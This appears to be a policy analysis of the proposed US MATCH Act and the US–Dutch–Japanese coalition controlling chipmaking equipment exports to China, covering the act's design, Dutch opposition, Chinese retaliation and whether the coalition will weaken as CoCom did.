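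The act reaches foreign firms by covering any item that has American content or contains a chip presumably made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all modern machines would meet at least one of these tests.

Under the MATCH Act, an ally that matched the American controls later could get relief from them. If Washington then concluded that the ally had weakened its own rules, it would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days. The act would expire after five years. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened governments with a penalty that presidents could waive, whereas the MATCH Act would penalise companies and allow only one postponement.

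### Would the threat make allies join?

The act changes an ally's decision because the ally's firms might lose their Chinese sales even if its government refused to cooperate. The extra cost of joining is then:

Extra cost = (1 − p) × lost sales + extra retaliation

Here p is the chance that American controls would stop the sales anyway. In a hypothetical example, joining the coalition costs a country's firms $100 million a year in sales and brings another $30 million in Chinese retaliation.

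| Chance that US controls stop the sales anyway | Sales lost only by joining | Extra retaliation | Extra cost of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $30 million | $130 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $30 million | $80 million |
| 90% | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |

A credible American threat removes most of an ally's commercial reason to stay out of the coalition. It does not reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, and it could even give the ally's government a reason to refuse to join, since ministers could tell Beijing that Washington had forced their companies to stop selling. China would then lose access to the machines without the ally having joined. That might suit American officials for a few years, but they would be relying on foreign companies to obey rules that the companies' own governments opposed.

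### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that by mid-July lawmakers had moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two measures on AI chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than one that needs its own vote.

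Support grew in November after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said there was a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The scandal concerned an American company's chips, but it also helped a bill that mainly targets Dutch and Japanese machines. It can't be the main reason the bill got so far, because the plan to use the defence bill was already four months old.

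On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three measures to the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and cites Bloomberg as expecting the text within days. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

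Negotiators had also softened the part on servicing. ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission, which the April text required officials to refuse. This could save ASML a good deal of business if officials approved many requests. It wouldn't resolve the Dutch objection of principle, because Washington would still decide what a Dutch company may do in China.

One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. That would limit a president's freedom to trade chip controls for concessions, as happened with the H20. The third measure would require companies to track advanced chips shipped abroad.

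### What the Dutch and others say

The Dutch began with private talks. By late June, cabinet members had gone to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left one meeting mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was still confident of a compromise in September.

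By November the Dutch government was campaigning publicly against the MATCH Act. The foreign ministry told Politico that measures reaching beyond US borders were "unacceptable between partners" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Dutch aimed to make sure the act did not pass (The News International, 2026, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*). Two days later Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

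Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington could damage the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 4 December, Jetten also announced a direct appeal to Congress, amid growing European concern (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). The cabinet has also sought support in Brussels (DutchReview, *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*).

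In 2023 Dutch ministers would not confirm that they had an agreement with Washington. The Dutch are objecting publicly now, which may be partly for Beijing's benefit, since Berendsen's comments there do the Netherlands no harm if Congress passes the bill anyway. Berendsen objected to unilateral American decisions and insisted that the Netherlands would make its own choices on export controls. That position is compatible with the existing Dutch rules, and with tighter ones if the Dutch write them.

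In October ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, repeated the company's 2023 warning that restrictions would push China to develop its own machines. ASML still wants to avoid new limits, though it has less revenue at stake because it expects China's share of its revenue to fall from nearly a third in 2025 to about a fifth in 2026. American toolmakers have the opposite interest, because they already face tighter restrictions than their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

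The loudest objections have come from the Netherlands, although the act would also restrict Japan's Tokyo Electron. China condemned the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains.

### China raises the cost of membership

China has restricted exports that all three members need, but only some of its measures were a response to chip controls.

| Date | Chinese measure | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
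| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics | US, Dutch and Japanese chip controls |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | US equipment rule of the day before |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | US tariffs |
| 4 October 2025 | Ban on exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | Dutch order over the company |
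| 9 October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, reaching some goods made abroad | US trade and export restrictions |
| 6 January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports for Japan's military | Japanese remarks about Taiwan |

China's April 2025 controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, applied to every country. Within about two months, companies including Suzuki in Japan and several parts suppliers in Europe had to stop some production. In October China extended the controls to foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, copying the logic of the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended the October rules for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, but kept the April licensing requirements.

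Nexperia makes simple chips, many of them for cars, and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power to block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories four days later. Nexperia did most of its final assembly in China, so carmakers soon ran short of parts, and Honda stopped work at a factory in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after 50 days, as China began allowing some shipments again.

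The Nexperia order had nothing to do with lithography, and the Dutch kept their controls on ASML throughout. But American policy played a part in the dispute. The day before the Dutch acted, the United States had extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on the list, so Nexperia faced American restrictions as long as Wingtech owned it.

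China's measures against Japan followed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. A day after banning dual-use exports for Japan's military, China opened a trade investigation into a Japanese chemical used in chipmaking. In February 2026 it barred 20 Japanese companies and institutions from buying Chinese dual-use goods. Japan would probably have faced these measures even if it had never restricted chip equipment.

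These losses therefore matter mostly as a warning of what China could do if the Netherlands or Japan accepted the American demands. It would be wrong to add them up and attribute the total to joining the coalition. So far the United States has made the clearest concession on export controls in return for Chinese minerals, by allowing sales of the H20.

### Why controls might weaken

Lind and Mastanduno expect the coalition to weaken, based on CoCom's experience. Control lists grow, which makes them harder to enforce and more expensive for partners. Goods leak to the target, partners start to suspect each other, and some eventually sell what they had promised to withhold. They think these problems will be worse than in CoCom's day because partners fear the target less and trade with it more.

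President Biden's advisers had promised a "small yard" of restricted goods with a "high fence" around it. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." They give three reasons why it expands. First, China deliberately combines civilian and military industry, so almost any advanced technology can look dangerous. Second, crises produce new controls, as in 2023, when Washington blacklisted six Chinese aerospace firms after a spy balloon flew over the United States. Third, politicians gain by accusing their opponents of leaving loopholes.

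The MATCH Act fits this account well because it would enlarge the list and it gained support during a scandal. It would also impose controls on allied firms over their governments' objections, the tool Lind and Mastanduno most wanted Washington to avoid.

CoCom's history only partly supports the claim about growing lists, since its members made large cuts in 1954 and 1958. Any member could also block additions, because CoCom required unanimous agreement. The chip coalition has no committee or common list. When the United States adds equipment that its partners don't, their rules diverge further, and American companies complain that they are losing customers to foreign competitors. The MATCH Act is largely a response to that complaint.

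### Are a few suppliers easier to hold together?

The main reason to expect this coalition to last longer is that so few companies can supply the machines. CoCom had to control computers, machine tools and hundreds of other goods that factories in many countries could make. When French firms broke the rules, Toshiba Machine learned of it and followed. If ASML stops selling EUV machines, no other company can fill the order, so the Dutch government doesn't have to worry that a rival will profit from its restraint.

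Large machines are also easier to track than chips. A lithography machine fills several shipping containers and needs the maker's engineers to install it, whereas a smuggler can hide AI chips in an ordinary shipment of computers. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Lind and Mastanduno doubt that the coalition will last, even though they accept that chipmaking is about as favourable a case as a coalition could have. Each of the few suppliers is indispensable, so a single government can wreck the controls, and China knows which governments to pressure. The coalition's advantage is also limited to certain machines. Chinese companies already sell etching and deposition equipment in large quantities, and when the Dutch and Japanese give up sales of such machines, they delay China for less time than they do by withholding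 lithography equipment.

The MATCH Act partly accounts for this. Officials would add a type of machine to the list only if no Chinese company makes it in high volume and to a comparable standard. But they would judge Chinese production as of the day the act became law. If Chinese toolmakers caught up in 2029, the definition would still cover the machine until the act expired, and allied firms would lose sales while delaying China little or not at all.

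### Repealed, not extended or poorly enforced

A coalition can weaken in several ways, and so far the chip coalition has mostly failed to extend its rules.

| Control | Repealed or loosened? | Extended since it began? | Evidence of poor enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese equipment licences | No | Yes, in 2024 and 2025 | Little for whole machines, some for parts |
| US equipment controls | No | Yes, in 2023 and 2024 | Some, mainly through front companies |
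| US limits on AI chips | Yes, for the H20 and H200 | Yes, in November 2026 | Strong, through smuggling |
| Servicing of machines already in China | No common rule to repeal | No | – |

The equipment controls don't yet follow the pattern that Lind and Mastanduno describe. The lists have grown and the partners are quarrelling, but no partner is known to have started selling what it had agreed to withhold. The large Chinese purchases that worry Congress were mostly legal because the machines were not on the Dutch or Japanese lists, so better enforcement would not have stopped them. If the reports of Zeiss lenses in a Chinese machine are right, that would be a more serious failure, because the lenses would help China replace the one supplier it can't do without.

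The AI-chip controls have been loosened more and enforced less well than the equipment controls, and the United States made the chip rules alone. This is evidence against blaming allies for every weakness. It gives only weak support to the argument about irreplaceable suppliers, because Nvidia's chips are also hard to replace and smugglers still get them. How easily a product can be moved and resold seems to matter as much as how many companies make it.

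The allies have resisted restrictions on servicing the longest. The original partner rules came into force 15 months after the first reported request on DUV machines, but the request on servicing has been outstanding for more than twice that long. By refusing it, the allies let Chinese factories keep their foreign machines running, so the coalition can become less effective even while every rule from 2023 remains in place.

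It is too early to say that the coalition has outlasted CoCom's early unity. CoCom made the first large cut to its common lists 51 months after approving them. The Dutch and Japanese rules have both been in force for 39 months and will reach 51 months in December 2027. If the MATCH Act passes this month, its deadline will fall before then.
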